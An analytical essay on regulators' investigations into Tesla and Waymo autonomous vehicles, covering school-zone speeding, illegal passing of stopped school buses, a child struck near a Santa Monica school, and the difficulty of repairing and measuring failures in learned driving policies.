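A car may exceed the speed limit because its system has the wrong limit for the road or because someone has allowed it to go faster. Tesla's supervised system lets the driver choose a speed profile, from Sloth, the slowest, to Mad Max, the fastest. When Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025, it said in the release notes that cars would drive faster and change lanes more often than in Hurry, the next fastest profile. Drivers soon posted videos of cars travelling well above the limit, and NHTSA said it had contacted Tesla for information.

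Tesla holds the driver responsible for the car's speed, and NHTSA likewise said that the person behind the wheel must obey traffic law. That fairly describes the law on driver assistance, but it doesn't make the profiles harmless. The car can speed even when its perception and maps work perfectly, because the speeding comes from its choice of action. The UN and EU rules against exceeding the limit do not cover driver assistance.

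Tesla can't make the same argument for its robotaxis. A petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 alleges that they exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened case DP26010 on 9 October, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) for the case covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and lists no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three video links. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition and that Tesla did not immediately comment.

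The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices that it is speeding can't simply brake. Tesla began commercial service with the car in Austin less than three weeks before the petition arrived, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026), which opened a separate inquiry into the car's certification.

Three videos can show that a car sped on those occasions, provided that the speed, the place and the school-zone hours are all clear, but they can't show why. Suppose a car passes a school at 30 mph in the morning, when the limit there drops from 30 to 20 mph. If its software had the limit as 30, the fault lies in perception or in a map that lacks the school's hours. If the software had the limit as 20, the fault lies in the choice of speed. Tesla could probably settle this quickly from its logs.

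According to a Claims Journal headline, a Belgian safety group found that the supervised product often misreads speed limits. The robotaxis use a closely related policy, so they may share this weakness, but they could also have better maps of the few cities where they operate.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children getting off and then went by the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October (*ODI Resume*, PE25013, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

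Waymo traced the problem to a software update dated 20 August 2025. Its explanation, filed with NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is more specific than anything in the public Tesla files. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the software then sometimes classified a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

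These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. The fault was in their prediction and in their choice of action, which prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company updated every car between 5 and 17 November to reverse this priority, and filed the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

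The repair did not end the violations. The Austin school district reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the update took almost two weeks to reach the whole fleet. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and asked whether it would stop operating at school times, as the district had requested. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by late January, including some after the December recall. Waymo has declined to limit its service near schools, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

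One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

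In this case, the software correctly stopped the car but could not interpret the scene with confidence, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Changing the priority between two driving rules would not have helped. To prevent the error, Waymo would have needed better perception, better-trained assistants, or a rule that keeps the car stationary when an assistant's answer contradicts its sensor data. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

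On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has not been cited for passing school buses since March. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the public version of the filing omits the total number of incidents.

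A majority of incidents after the repair doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the fleet probably drove far more miles in that period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, in which the fleet would have driven roughly 18 million miles at its pace at the time. In the 28 weeks from the repair to the end of May, the growing fleet would have covered 84 million miles at 3 million a week. If there had been 20 incidents before the repair and 30 after it, the rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.36 per million miles. The repair would then have partly worked, which may still not be enough for a recall remedy.

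### Repairing a learned policy

A learned policy may contain no written rule to correct. Its developer can instead add examples of the right behaviour to the training data, or change the reward, and retrain it. Training adjusts parameters that affect many situations, so a policy that becomes more careful around school buses may also begin stopping for parked buses with their lights off.

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter that keeps the car stopped while a stop arm is out. This is easier to verify, but it works only if the car recognises the stop arm. Correcting a map is even simpler, but it fixes the problem at only one location. If that is how Tesla dealt with the intersection in Joppa, cars could still fail at other intersections with a similar layout.

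A company can also keep its cars away from places where the problem occurs. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some had driven past ramp closures into construction zones. In November it recalled 4,488 after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final repair for the second problem, so it kept its cars off freeways, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The restriction works immediately and doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

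An old failure can return because each release changes the system around the repair. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from such a change. The features for making way for buses did no known harm until engineers changed how the system predicted other road users. Waymo didn't state in its filing whether the prediction component was a neural network, but its general description of the system suggests that it was. Programmers call this problem a regression, and it also occurs in ordinary software. It is harder to avoid in learned systems because nobody can tell by inspecting a new set of parameters which behaviours it will affect.

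The usual defence is to keep every known failure as a test and run all of them before each release. A replay of the Atlanta incident shows whether the new version stays stopped in that scene, but not whether it would if the bus stood at another angle or a car behind honked. It takes about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. Waymo can run that many in simulation overnight, but the result depends on whether the simulated buses and the drivers around them behave like real ones.

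Wilson reports that Waymo argues recall procedures suit physical repairs better than continually changing software. The argument has some merit, because Waymo's recall concerned software that no longer ran on any of its cars. But the procedure also produced the only detailed public account of the fault, and a recorded completion date that NHTSA could check later incidents against.

### The collision in Santa Monica

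On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for case PE26001, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

Waymo said in a public statement that its car detected the child as soon as the child emerged, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The claim is plausible, because at a braking rate of 7 m/s², the car would only have to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human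 driver to produce this difference in speed.

However, the comparison appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the Waymo. Under constant braking, the distance that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop one travelling at √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of the child. A careful driver who had noticed the children and the double-parked cars might well have been driving that slowly.

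NHTSA is investigating the speed the car chose before the child appeared. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, and how the system is meant to behave there, including whether it keeps to posted limits. If Waymo's account is right, perception worked well and any fault lies in that choice of speed. The file that opened the investigation gives neither the car's speed nor the speed limit, and it does not conclude that there was a fault.

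Koopman and colleagues argued, in discussing hidden pedestrians in RSS, that the right amount of caution depends on the circumstances. Children near a school are a very clear reason for a driver to be cautious.

### Counting violations without a denominator

Case files show that a failure can happen and, as in Joppa and Austin, that it can recur. Estimating how often it happens also requires the distance driven and the share of violations that are reported. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, but the agency's opening file doesn't include that figure.

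Even with the mileage, the rate of violations could not be calculated without knowing what share of them are reported. Suppose Teslas had driven 3 billion miles with FSD engaged, and NHTSA had received 80 reports. If one violation in ten leads to a report, there were 800 violations, or one every 3.75 million miles, but if only one in a thousand does, there were 80,000, or one every 37,500 miles. Drivers who brake in time probably seldom write to a regulator, so the share reported may be very small. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA complaining of dangerous gaps in its data and accusing Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics.

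Tesla's supervised cars may have few reports because alert drivers intervene, so it is also wrong to compare these cars with robotaxis by counting reports.

The school-bus figures come closer to a rate, with 12 citations for Waymo in roughly 18 million miles, or one per 1.5 million miles. Miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can make this mistake only when it meets a stopped school bus. If that happened once every 5,000 miles, there would have been 3,600 encounters and one citation for every 300. Many violations also go unseen where buses have no cameras. Austin's buses have cameras that record both human drivers and Waymo cars that fail to stop. If the district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could calculate how often each group breaks the rule.
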